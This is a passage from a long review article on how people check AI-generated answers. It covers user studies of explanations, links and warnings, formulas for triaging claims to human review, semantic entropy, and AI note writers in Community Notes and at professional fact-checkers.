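|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 64.7% | 33 |
| Model's explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 25 |

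The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. People were also about equally confident in their judgements, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. A developer who measured only accuracy, confidence and speed would choose the explanation.

The acceptance rates point to a problem, since a perfect judge would have accepted 70% of the answers. They also make it possible to calculate how many errors people caught. Let *c* be the share of wrong answers that people rejected and *k* the share of right answers that they accepted. With 30% of answers wrong,

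accuracy = 0.7*k* + 0.3*c*

acceptance = 0.7*k* + 0.3(1 − *c*).

Subtracting one from the other gives *c* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6, and *k* then follows from either equation.

| Support | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 84% |
| Model's explanation | 41% | 98% |

People given the explanation missed about three in five wrong answers. Their overall accuracy was close to that of the other groups because they accepted nearly all the right answers, which were more than twice as common as wrong ones. These shares are estimates that assume exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group. Irons and colleagues charted accuracy on the wrong answers directly, and their statistical tests are consistent with the estimates. The explanation group scored about 1.2 standard deviations below the full-article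 group and about 1.8 below the paragraph group.

The effect of the support also depended on the type of answer. For single facts, such as a location, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation. People with the three paragraphs rejected 16% of the right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't contain everything needed to confirm a list or summary.

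Irons and colleagues connect their result with older research on automation. Software that gathers information tends to help people, while software that also recommends a decision can make them complacent and less able to notice its errors. People in the explanation group trusted their support no more than the other groups trusted theirs, but they had more trust in the AI that had filled in the table. They rated it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article and 4.3 for people with the paragraphs.

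The explanations came from an unusually poor checker, though. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not. In fact, one small open model from OpenAI wrote both the answers and the explanations, and its instructions for the explanations were to "justify why this answer is appropriate". It still sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, but it would probably have done so more often with neutral instructions. The 41% is therefore best treated as evidence of the risk of showing people a model's defence of an answer, which many products do. Checkers that try to find errors may do better.

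The errors were artificial as well. The model's real answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones, such as placing a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. Real hallucinations could be easier or harder to spot. The participants also had no stake in the data, and a professional who has to answer for a dataset might read an explanation more critically. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which people had hardly opened the support, so their figures describe people who used it, which many people wouldn't do in everyday use.

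### Explanations, links and contradictions

Assistants usually give an explanation and links together. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested each separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, and half its answers were wrong.

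| Theta's response | People right when Theta was right | People right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 32% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped people judge both right and wrong answers, though most people still accepted the wrong ones. The study deliberately used questions that fewer than half of people could answer unaided, so these figures overstate how often people accept wrong answers in general.

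People opened a link for only about a quarter of the responses that had links. Those who did could find the right answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the linked pages disagreed with it. The rest mostly took links as a sign of credibility. After a wrong answer with an explanation and links, people rated their confidence at 5.6 out of 7, although 77% of them were wrong. After a right answer without an explanation or links, they rated their confidence at 4.6.

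The links were also better than those in many real products. Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity, and all led to real and relevant pages. Links to pages that didn't contain the answer, like many of the citations discussed earlier, might have added credibility without giving anyone a way to find the error.

Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But there were only three such explanations, and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random, so the questions themselves may explain part of the effect. A checker could still point out contradictions, which would be most useful in long answers, where readers are likely to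 miss them.

### Whether better models make errors easier to spot

One might hope that a more capable model would also write explanations that reveal its mistakes. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this with a measure they call error verifiability. A rater judges whether an answer is right, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, depending on whether the answer was right and whether the rater's judgement without the explanation was right. They then work out the share of correct judgements with the explanation in each group and average the four shares:

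*v* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4.

If a model is right on 90% of questions and a rater accepts every answer, the rater's accuracy is 90%. But *v* is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 0.5, because the two groups of wrong answers count as much as the two groups of right ones. A higher score means the rater can tell wrong answers from right ones while seeing the explanation.

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on questions in mathematics and general knowledge. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because of differences on wrong answers. Training on human preferences made some errors by Tulu, a small open model, harder to catch. On school mathematics questions, raters had missed some wrong answers when they saw no explanation. With the explanation, they caught 72% of these before the training and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes all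 explanations more fluent and so removes clues that something is wrong. Another possible reason is that better models get only the harder questions wrong, where errors are harder to notice whatever the style.

Language models did nearly all the rating. In the only test with human raters, 19 students judged answers to 40 competition mathematics questions. They were right 84% of the time without the explanation and 81% with it. These students could work out many of the answers themselves, so the explanation gave them little new information.

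Rewriting an explanation to be clearer or simpler didn't reliably help the raters, and neither did adding doubts where the model's own confidence was low. Low confidence often didn't coincide with errors, so the doubts appeared in the wrong places. For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim in the explanation and mark the doubtful ones. This raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09 for all three models they tried, for example from 0.63 to 0.71. The marks are much like the output of an ordinary checker, so this is some evidence that checkers can help when they add information from outside the answer. However, a person may skip marks that a language model would read.

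### Highlighting, scores and warnings

Many checkers colour the text or attach a score to each sentence. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), Do, Ostrand and colleagues showed several such designs to 104 employees of a large technology company. Every design used the same answer about Beyoncé's films, which was roughly half wrong, and placed a Wikipedia paragraph beside it. One design coloured all the text from red to green, another highlighted only the doubtful parts, and a third showed numbers.

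Participants in Do and colleagues' study preferred the version that coloured each phrase. They said it made the answer easier to check, and they trusted the AI system more than when the same answer had no colours. They may have trusted it more because it showed its errors, which would be reasonable. But the study measured only opinions, and it couldn't have measured error detection because everyone saw the same answer repeatedly.

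*HILL* (Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that highlights possible hallucinations in ChatGPT's answers. Nine people tried prototypes, 17 answered a survey about the finished interface and five gave interviews. Six of the nine named links to sources among the most helpful features, and nobody named the disclaimer that the model could be wrong. One person explained that they already knew to be careful. Some people couldn't tell what the confidence score was based on. Small studies like these are a good way to find confusing features, but they can't show whether the tool prevents mistakes.

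People can even rate the worse tool more highly. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose cars using either a language model or an ordinary search engine. Those who used the language model were more satisfied even when their decisions were less accurate.

General warnings have performed poorly where researchers measured behaviour. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, and improved error detection in three tasks. This makes sense, because a notice under every answer gives no reason to doubt one answer more than another and can at most make people more cautious about all of them. General caution can still help if people are too trusting to begin with. Irons and colleagues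 cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" lowered trust and raised accuracy. In line with this, Zhu and colleagues found that adding doubt to every explanation worked at least as well as adding it only to those with the lowest model confidence.

Another approach is to have the model argue both sides. Si and colleagues gave one group two ChatGPT explanations for each claim, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. People then relied less on wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate overall than people given the Wikipedia paragraphs. One of the two explanations always has to defend something false. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. To argue against it, ChatGPT counted proposed missions as visits and took Neptune's 14 moons as evidence that it doesn't have more than 13. A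 careful reader will see that this makes no sense, but on an unfamiliar subject it may be hard to tell which of two confident arguments is the bad one. People given the paragraphs and a single explanation together were also no more accurate than those given the paragraphs alone.

A product could also detect signs that somebody isn't checking. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people did three tasks with an assistant whose answers contained planted errors. People whose work contained more of the errors tended to skim the answers, paste in whole passages and keep going back to the assistant's text. More careful users read the answers through and copied only the parts they needed. The product could suggest a check when somebody pastes an unread answer, though users might ignore the suggestion as easily as a warning.

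### What remains when the checker is gone

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) report in *Althea* some of the largest improvements from an AI checker, but these quickly disappeared. Their tool, Althea, searches the web, collects existing fact-checks and looks up ratings of sources. They tested it with 961 US adults on claims about health, politics and international affairs. One group read Althea's verdict with a summary of the evidence. Another explored the evidence step by step in a conversation with the tool. A third group searched for themselves, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, participants judged claims again without Althea.

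| Group | Right after the session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and summary | 84% | 58% | 61% |
| Guided exploration | 84% | 58% | 59% |
| Own search | 73% | not tested | 77% |
| Unrelated news | 59% | 49% | 61% |

With Althea, people did about 25 points better than those who had read unrelated news. Ten days later, they had lost most of that advantage on the claims they had already checked and had no advantage on new ones. Churina and colleagues conclude that people learn to verify claims by doing it themselves, and that a tool that does it for them improves their accuracy at the time but doesn't teach them a lasting skill.

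The finding that Althea's users gained no lasting skill is well supported, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two Althea groups and the news group. The advantage of searching alone is less certain, because Churina and colleagues recruited that group later and only 46% of its members came back after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% of the others. If the people who dropped out were worse at the task, the group's 77% score on the new claims is too high. However, the dropouts would have had to average about 47% to bring the whole group down to 61%, and Churina and colleagues report that the advantage remained after their own worst-case correction.

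It is also unclear what this group did. They were allowed to use any websites or tools, which could include chatbots, and the researchers didn't record which ones they used. They were supposed to judge the claims unaided in the second session, but an online survey can't easily prevent searching, and people who had practised it may have been the most likely to do it again. Earlier research cited by Churina and colleagues found that searching online can increase people's belief in false claims. The group's advantage therefore doesn't show that searching is always good practice.

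The loss of accuracy matters most to teachers, or to anyone who wants people to manage without a checker. Someone who always has the tool open would benefit each time, so the relevant results for them are those from right after the session, which were very good. But professional fact-checkers had already given verdicts on nearly all the claims, and Althea could look these up. For a new statement in a language model's answer, it would have to produce its own verdict. Its macro F1 on the AVeriTeC claims was only 0.57.

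### When assistance helps

Assistance has helped most when the tool had reliable information that people lacked. Althea could retrieve professional verdicts, and the human fact-checks in the headline study gave people confirmation that ChatGPT could rarely provide. Assistance helped least when people could already do the task, as the mathematics students could, or when the tool lacked the necessary information. People can also fail to benefit from an accurate model. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify a patient's condition and decide where to seek care. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary resources. Information can get lost between the person and the model, for example if the person leaves out a symptom.

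Studies also disagree partly because they use different comparisons. Even GPT-3.5's explanations raised people's accuracy by 15 points compared with no help. But showing people the evidence itself helped about as much, and left them better able to resist a wrong verdict than the explanations did.

Whether explanations or evidence give higher overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people judge its right answers correctly *g* points more often with an explanation than with evidence, and its wrong answers correctly *l* points less often. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, explanations give higher accuracy when *ag* is greater than (1 − *a*)*l*, or

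*a* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

The table applies this to the results above.

| Experiment | Evidence compared with the explanation | *g* | *l* | AI must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Wikipedia paragraphs | 8 | 19 | 70% |
| Irons and colleagues | Three paragraphs | 14 | 40 | 74% |
| Kim and colleagues | Links | 5 | 15 | 75% |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 7 | 33 | 82% |

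The thresholds are similar even though the tasks and models were different. In each of the three experiments, between 22% and 50% of the answers or verdicts were wrong, far above the rate in everyday answers from current models. At everyday error rates, explanations would give the higher overall accuracy in every row, but people using them would still miss more of the errors.

That success would have little value. This example assumes that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that people behave as they did in the CSIRO experiment.

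| Support | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 13 | 87 | 90% |
| Three paragraphs | 10 | 151 | 84% |
| Model's explanation | 30 | 18 | 95% |
| None, accept everything | 50 | 0 | 95% |

The explanation is barely more accurate than accepting every answer unread, even though it looks best. A user study must therefore report the share of errors caught separately from the share of right answers accepted, just as a benchmark must report both sensitivity and specificity. Which matters more depends on how serious a mistake would be. The calculation may also overstate the benefit of every kind of support, because people who rarely see an error could become less watchful than participants who saw errors in one of every three or four answers.

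Cost is a weak reason to avoid experiments like these. At 17 minutes per person and $12 an hour, paying the 162 participants in the CSIRO study cost about $550, not counting fees and the researchers' time. Studies with doctors or lawyers would cost far more, as would studies that follow people through weeks of ordinary work.

A harder objection to answer is that a checker's accuracy in isolation might predict its usefulness well enough. A full table of ChatGPT's verdicts would have predicted part of the disappointing result with headlines, and better verdicts should help people who tend to follow them. To settle the question, researchers would have to give people several checkers of known accuracy, all with the same interface, and see whether they ranked the same by usefulness as by accuracy, which none of these experiments did.

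## Dividing the work between automated filtering and human review

Seo and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes to check each disputed claim. At that speed, 10,000 claims would take one person 667 hours, or about 17 working weeks. Most arrangements that involve people therefore use triage, in which software decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain or high-stakes ones to a person. That person may be a professional fact-checker, a volunteer, or the user who asked the question and has time to look up only two or three claims out of twenty.

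### When a claim is worth reviewing

Let *p* be the chance that a claim is false, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches the error if there is one, *H* the harm the error would do, and *K* the cost of the review. On average a review prevents *pcH* of harm, so it is worth doing if

*pcH* > *K*, or *p* > *K* / (*cH*).

In an invented example, suppose a reviewer earns $30 an hour, takes four minutes per claim and catches 80% of errors, so *K* is $2 and *c* is 0.8. If a wrong release date for a film does $5 of harm, the date is worth reviewing only if it is more likely false than true. If a wrong dose in a patient leaflet does $10,000 of harm, a 0.025% chance of error is enough to justify review. A system that sends people only the claims its checker rates as uncertain would get both cases wrong, because it would pass a dose at 99% confidence and send the film date to a reviewer.

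Reviewers also reject true claims. In the CSIRO experiment, people with the full article rejected about 9% of the right answers. If *f* is the chance of this mistake and *G* the harm it does, the condition becomes

*pcH* > *K* + (1 − *p*)*fG*.

Human review can do more harm than good when reviewers wrongly reject true claims. If a claim has a 1% chance of being false and an error would do $500 of harm, a review that catches 80% of errors prevents $4 of harm on average and costs $2. But if the reviewer also rejects 9% of true claims, and each of those mistakes costs $50, the review does about $4.50 of harm on average, so it would be better not to review the claim.

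When reviewers don't have time to check every claim worth reviewing, the best order is from highest to lowest *pcH* / *K*, the harm prevented per dollar or minute of review.

Professional fact-checkers already weigh similar factors informally. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) reports that they balance the possible harm to health, democracy or emergency response against the effort of checking. Some claims about statistics are virtually impossible to verify because the government publishes no reliable figures. For these, *c* is close to zero, so a review achieves little however harmful the claim is. In *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024), 16 professional fact-checkers used a prototype that ranked claims on several factors. They treated the factors as a hierarchy, which is simpler than multiplying them together and probably more realistic, since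 nobody knows *H* precisely.

Software can guess at harm from a claim's topic, for example by treating all doses and legal deadlines as serious. Estimating *p* is harder.

### Asking the model again

A claim is a good candidate for human review if the checker found no evidence that settles it or if two methods disagree. The medical system CHECK brings in a human reviewer in the second case. Signals that a claim needs review can also come from the language model itself. One of the best known is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations.

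The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, usually by testing whether each of two answers entails the other. "1930" and "Clyde Tombaugh found it in 1930" belong in one group if the question was when Pluto was discovered. If group *i* contains a share *q*ᵢ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

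−Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ.

Suppose seven of ten answers give 1930, two give 1931 and one gives 1915. With natural logarithms, the entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.80 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A developer might have a person check every claim with an entropy above 0.5.

This test misses consistent errors. If the model learned the wrong year in training and repeats it ten times, the entropy is 0, the same as for a consistent right answer. Asking a different model helps only partly. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. The test can also raise false alarms. A model asked to name one of Pluto's five moons might name each equally often, which gives an entropy of 1.61 even though every answer is right.

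### Certainty, consistency and votes

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* combines two signals to decide how much searching a claim needs. To measure certainty, it asks the model whether the claim is true and separately adds up the probabilities of the tokens that mean "true" (*p*ₜ) and those that mean "false" (*p*_f). Certainty is the difference |*p*ₜ − *p*_f|, except that it counts as 1 whenever the two most likely tokens mean the same thing. This exception can badly overstate certainty. If "True" has a probability of 0.35, "true" 0.33 and "False" 0.32, the certainty is 1, although the model puts nearly a third of the probability on the opposite verdict.

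To measure consistency, the model generates several explanations assuming the claim is true and several more assuming it is false. An entailment model estimates the probability that the explanations in each pair contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average. For example, if the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the right answer will mention Canberra under both assumptions, so its explanations agree. A model that hasn't may produce explanations supporting Sydney in one set and Canberra in the other. The paper illustrates low consistency with two different explanations, that people often mistake Sydney for the capital and that Canberra is the capital. These don't contradict each other, so they would be rated consistent under the formula.

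The most useful case is a claim with high certainty and low consistency, which may be a confident hallucination. The software takes the two explanations that contradict each other most and has the model write a search query about the disputed point. If certainty is low and consistency is high, the model first identifies the missing information and then searches for it.

To test the signals, the researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident but right 70% of the time has a gap of 20 points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, the gap was 23.5 points when the model was asked how confident it was, and 12.9 with the combined signal. For GPT-4o mini on claims that need several facts, the gap fell from 39.4 to 20.8. These are large improvements, but an estimate that is off by about 13 or 21 points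 on average can't serve as *p* in the review rule, where the threshold may be 1% or less, so it is better used to rank claims. The method also never sends a claim to a person, though a developer could easily add that step for claims that remain doubtful after the longest search.

A simpler approach is to count votes. Wei, Min and colleagues (2026), in *EpiQAL*, built a set of multiple-choice questions about epidemiology from research articles and had three language models check the answer options. Each model voted three times on whether to keep each option. The software rejected options with fewer than five of the nine votes and accepted those with six or more. If an option got exactly five, a person looked at the evidence and decided. People reviewed only 1.5% to 3.9% of the options, depending on the type of question.

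The range for human review, exactly five of nine votes, is very narrow. If each vote were a coin toss, an option would fall in that range only about 25% of the time, so software would settle three quarters of even the most uncertain options. The rule also misses the clearest disagreements between models. If two models vote for an option in all three runs and the third always rejects it, the option gets six votes and passes without review. An option can get exactly five votes only if at least one model's votes differ between runs. Since models from different companies give more independent evidence than repeated runs of one model, a split between them would be a better reason to involve a person.

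The finished questions nevertheless seem good. Three doctoral students with biomedical training graded 120 of them, and the average correctness score was at least 2.81 out of 3 for every type. But Wei and colleagues were building a test, so, unlike a checker, they could discard doubtful options.

### What the filter misses

Suppose 300 of 10,000 claims are false. A filter flags 90% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, so people review 1,240 claims, of which 270 are false and 970 are true. If they catch 80% of the false claims they review, they remove 216. That leaves 84 false claims, including 54 that reviewers accepted and 30 that they never saw. If they had reviewed all 10,000 claims and still caught 80% of the false ones, 60 would have been left.

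With the filter, reviewers do about an eighth of the reading and remove 216 errors instead of 240. If they wrongly reject 5% of the true claims they read, they also reject only about 49 true claims, compared with 485 without the filter. Reading everything might not catch more errors, because people get tired. If the extra reading lowered reviewers' catch rate from 80% to below 72%, they would miss more than 84 false claims, which is more than they miss with the filter.

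Reviewers can't correct the 30 errors that the filter passed, because they never see them. The system's overall catch rate is the filter's rate multiplied by the reviewers' rate, here 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, so it can never be higher than the filter's. Hiring expert reviewers can raise only the reviewers' rate.

A developer can make the filter stricter, but each additional error then takes more work to find. The last column of the table compares each setting with the row above it, and the first row with no review. The rates for the lenient and strict filters are invented.

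| Filter | Claims people read | False claims left | Extra readings per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 70%, flags 3% of true claims | 501 | 132 | 3 |
| Middle: catches 90%, flags 10% | 1,240 | 84 | 15 |
| Strict: catches 97%, flags 30% | 3,201 | 67 | 117 |
| None: people read everything | 10,000 | 60 | 944 |

At $2 per reading, moving from the middle setting to the strict one costs about $230 per additional error caught, and moving from the strict setting to reading everything costs about $1,900 per additional error. Even the middle setting is too expensive for film dates, but having people read everything may be worth the cost for drug doses.

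To find out what a filter misses, reviewers have to check claims it passed, and a small sample isn't enough. In the example, the filter passes 8,760 claims, of which 30 are false, so a random sample of 300 would contain one false claim on average and often none. If reviewers found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the passed claims were false, which could still mean 87 errors. Developers can also add known false claims to the filter's input and count how many it passes. This gives a more precise estimate for the same effort, provided the added errors resemble the real ones.

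### Finding the claims worth a fact-checker's time

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, uses software to select claims and leaves the verdict to its staff. On a typical weekday its tools process about a third of a million sentences from news sites, broadcasts, podcasts and social media. A language model trained on labelled examples sorts the sentences by type, such as claims about quantities, cause and effect, or the future. The software drops predictions, because nobody can verify them yet. Tens of thousands of claims remain after this kind of filtering. Another program scores each one for "checkworthiness", and fact-checkers see the highest-scoring claims each morning, grouped by topic.

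Skimming 30,000 claims at ten seconds each would take one person 83 hours, so in practice the score determines which claims the fact-checkers read. They can also search everything the tools have collected to find claims that scored too low.

According to *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), Full Fact's AI team asks models only questions they can answer from the text itself, such as who is making a claim or whether two claims mean the same thing. The team never asks a model whether a claim is true, because it believes no model can answer reliably. This rule is stricter than the evidence requires, since some automated checkers do well with good sources, but it keeps a model's wrong verdict from influencing the fact-checker.

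Full Fact's tools reuse human verdicts. When a politician repeats a claim that Full Fact has already checked, the software alerts the staff, who can ask for a correction. An early version compared sentences by meaning and often confused different people or places, so it might have matched a claim about crime in Leeds with one about crime in Leicester. The team added a component that identifies names, and trained another model to predict whether two claims match.

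Full Fact's evidence that the tools help comes mainly from users. More than 25 Arabic-language fact-checking organisations tried them, and 15 completed surveys before and after. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 found their work significantly faster, and that 12 could check speeches live, including seven that could not before. Full Fact sells licences for the tools, and the organisations that answered may have been the most satisfied. The survey also couldn't show which important claims the software had failed to select. All the organisations lost access after Google cut its funding in 2025, and many have said their work suffered.

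### A verdict first, then a fact-checker

RealTiCheck, from the University of California San Diego, gives a verdict on claims from the last 24 hours so that fact-checkers can concentrate on the difficult ones. Homeland Security Newswire's *New AI-powered Tool Aims to Support Professional Fact-Checkers* describes how it works. For each claim, a language model writes five questions that challenge it and searches the user's chosen news outlets for answers. The software splits the top ten results for each question into passages and looks for evidence in each passage. A final program combines the evidence into a verdict on whether the sources support the claim. Deepak Kumar, who led the research, stresses that the tool doesn't label claims true or false.

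The team presented RealTiCheck at a computer security conference in November 2026. They had tested it on 174 English-language claims chosen by fact-checkers, all less than a day old and from mainstream news. Seven professional fact-checkers reviewed its verdicts and agreed with 87% of them, or about 151. The margin of error for a sample this size is about five percentage points either way.

This is a good result for claims so recent that little has been written about them. But the fact-checkers were reviewing the tool's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. A stronger test would have them judge the claims without seeing the verdicts.

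The 87% agreement rate also combines easy and difficult claims, and triage depends on how the 23 or so disagreements divide between them. If the tool had marked all the disputed claims as difficult, fact-checkers could safely skip the rest. If the disagreements were spread evenly, about one in eight of the skipped verdicts would be wrong. To judge this, readers would need separate agreement rates for confident and doubtful verdicts, along with the numbers of misses and false alarms.

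### AI writers and human raters on X

In the Community Notes programme on the social network X, volunteers and software write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that language models write notes alongside people, that only people rate them, and that developers use the ratings to improve the models.

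X opened the programme to AI writers in 2025. Eight of them wrote 50.3% of all notes visible to readers in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to the news site Indicator. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), which X's Keith Coleman co-wrote, credits AI writers with supporting 86% growth in helpful notes. X has also tested a feature that lets contributors request an AI draft and then rate it or suggest improvements, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*.

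Whether AI notes are better than human ones depends on the comparison. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a think tank's analysis of seven months of data, found that raters judged 18.0% of AI notes helpful, more than double the rate for human notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared 1,614 notes from one AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters judged more of the human notes helpful, 18.0% against 13.1% of the AI notes.

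AI writers may do well overall because they write about different posts than people do. Coleman and colleagues found that most of the AI notes rated helpful were on posts for which no person had proposed a note. Comparing notes on the same posts removes this difference, but it put the AI writer at a disadvantage. Its notes arrived later and so collected fewer ratings, and X's algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. The AI and human notes had similar average helpfulness scores. CJR, a journalism magazine, likewise reports that, among notes that receive a rating, AI notes are found helpful about as often as human ones, and that quality varies a lot between AI writers.

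Raters judge whether a note is helpful, so none of these figures measures accuracy. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, built an AI note writer for the 2026 US midterm elections. Several models select posts, draft notes and check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before the raters see it. She reports in Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that an accurate, neutral note may still fail to win enough support. Claims about polling hours are easy to check on official websites, but rumours about events that have just happened are much harder, because the software first has to work out where and when they took place.

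The human stage is also slow. A 2025 study reported by Fortune (2025) found that more than 90% of notes never appeared, and that the rest took 14 days on average. A typical note probably appears much faster than that average suggests. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, half of the human notes rated helpful reached that status within 5.9 hours, and half of the AI notes rated helpful did so within 7.4 hours. But even a few hours can be too long. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you* (2026) quotes a study of 237,180 posts with notes and their reposts, which found that notes reduce a post's spread once they appear but often appear after its most viral stage.

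AI writers can't solve this problem as long as people do all the rating, and they may make it worse by producing more notes. X has therefore introduced models that direct raters to the notes most likely to succeed. This saves the volunteers time, but like any filter, it can hold back a good note, which raters then have no chance to approve.

### Correcting the model's reasoning

Triage leaves people with the hardest claims, for which simply accepting or rejecting a verdict may not be enough. *Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an expert correct the reasoning behind a verdict. A model searches for evidence and proposes a verdict along with its "thinking trace", the step-by-step text it writes before answering. The expert comments on the trace in ordinary language, and a second module turns each comment into an edit that removes or changes a step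 or adds guidance for the rest of the reasoning. The model then continues from the edited trace to a new verdict, and the process repeats until the expert is satisfied.

In one example, a model wrongly accepted a claim about gun laws. It had relied on an inauthentic source and treated a ban on assault weapons as a ban on all guns. An expert could tell the system to remove the steps based on that source and to keep the two kinds of ban apart.

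The expert could also write these corrections in an ordinary chat, but the faulty reasoning would stay in the conversation and could still influence the model. Sahnan and colleagues observed that models corrected this way often ignored part of the feedback. They also argue mathematically that editing can do better than dialogue, because it can delete a mistaken step, while dialogue can only add text after it. The argument assumes that the edits are right.

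In the automatic tests, Co-FactChecker did better than chat-based methods and systems without human help. But another language model stood in for the expert and could read the published fact-check for each claim. The tests therefore show that the system uses correct feedback well, but a real expert would have to find the answer first. People who tried both methods preferred Co-FactChecker to chat and rated its reasoning and verdicts as better. In the review rule, such a tool should raise *c*, the chance of catching an error, but it takes the expert longer, which raises *K*. It makes most sense for a small number of claims with serious consequences.

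### What fact-checkers think of the tools

In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers about Community Notes and AI writers. Most saw both as additions to their work. Volunteers can cover local issues and new rumours that professionals would never get to, and some fact-checkers watch the notes to see which claims are spreading. One called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Others complained that anonymous contributors follow no common standard, that notes arrive too late, and that the system works worst on contentious subjects, where readers most need it.

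Many already used AI to transcribe recordings, summarise documents, gather evidence and find earlier fact-checks. They thought it could also help draft notes and combine several people's contributions into one. But they worried about invented sources, bias and a poor grasp of local politics and language, and many thought that AI shouldn't publish notes without human oversight. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (2026), by the same researchers, covers 28 organisations working in 41 countries and finds large differences between them. Some only experiment with chatbots, while others have built their own systems or offer the public a fact-checking chatbot. They commonly complained that the models' output varies, that statements are hard to trace to their sources, and that quality differs between languages.

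These interviews are good evidence of what professionals will accept, but weaker evidence of how well the tools work. Fact-checkers have an interest in the outcome because Meta replaced its professional partners in the United States with a version of Community Notes. However, their objections match results from elsewhere, such as the invented citations and the delays on X.

Bozkurt and colleagues developed a model with several tiers from the interviews. Users flag posts, and AI classifies each one and assigns it to volunteers or professionals. Volunteers write notes on simple, low-stakes claims with help from AI, and professionals investigate complex or high-stakes ones. Volunteers can pass a claim on to the professionals if it proves harder than it looked, which corrects some routing errors. This wouldn't catch a harmful claim that users never flagged, or one that both the AI and the volunteers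 classed as minor. Bozkurt and colleagues call for tests of how accurate, fast and credible such combined systems are. Those tests should include a sample of the claims that never reached a professional.

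## What an educated human adds to the final judgement

If software filters claims and a person decides the rest, the person has to judge those claims better than the software would. The word "expert" covers three abilities that don't always go together. General education gives someone practice in reading and reasoning. Subject knowledge lets a pharmacist notice that an answer about ibuprofen leaves out its interaction with warfarin. Verification skill means knowing how to find out who runs a website, where a quotation came from and whether two reports are independent. An educated human needs subject knowledge or verification skill to make the final judgement, and general education guarantees neither.

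### Why historians did worse than fact-checkers

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people evaluate live websites: ten historians who taught at universities or colleges, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students. All the historians had doctorates, as did one fact-checker. Historians evaluate sources for a living, and Wineburg told Stanford News (2017) that "we expected them to be experts".

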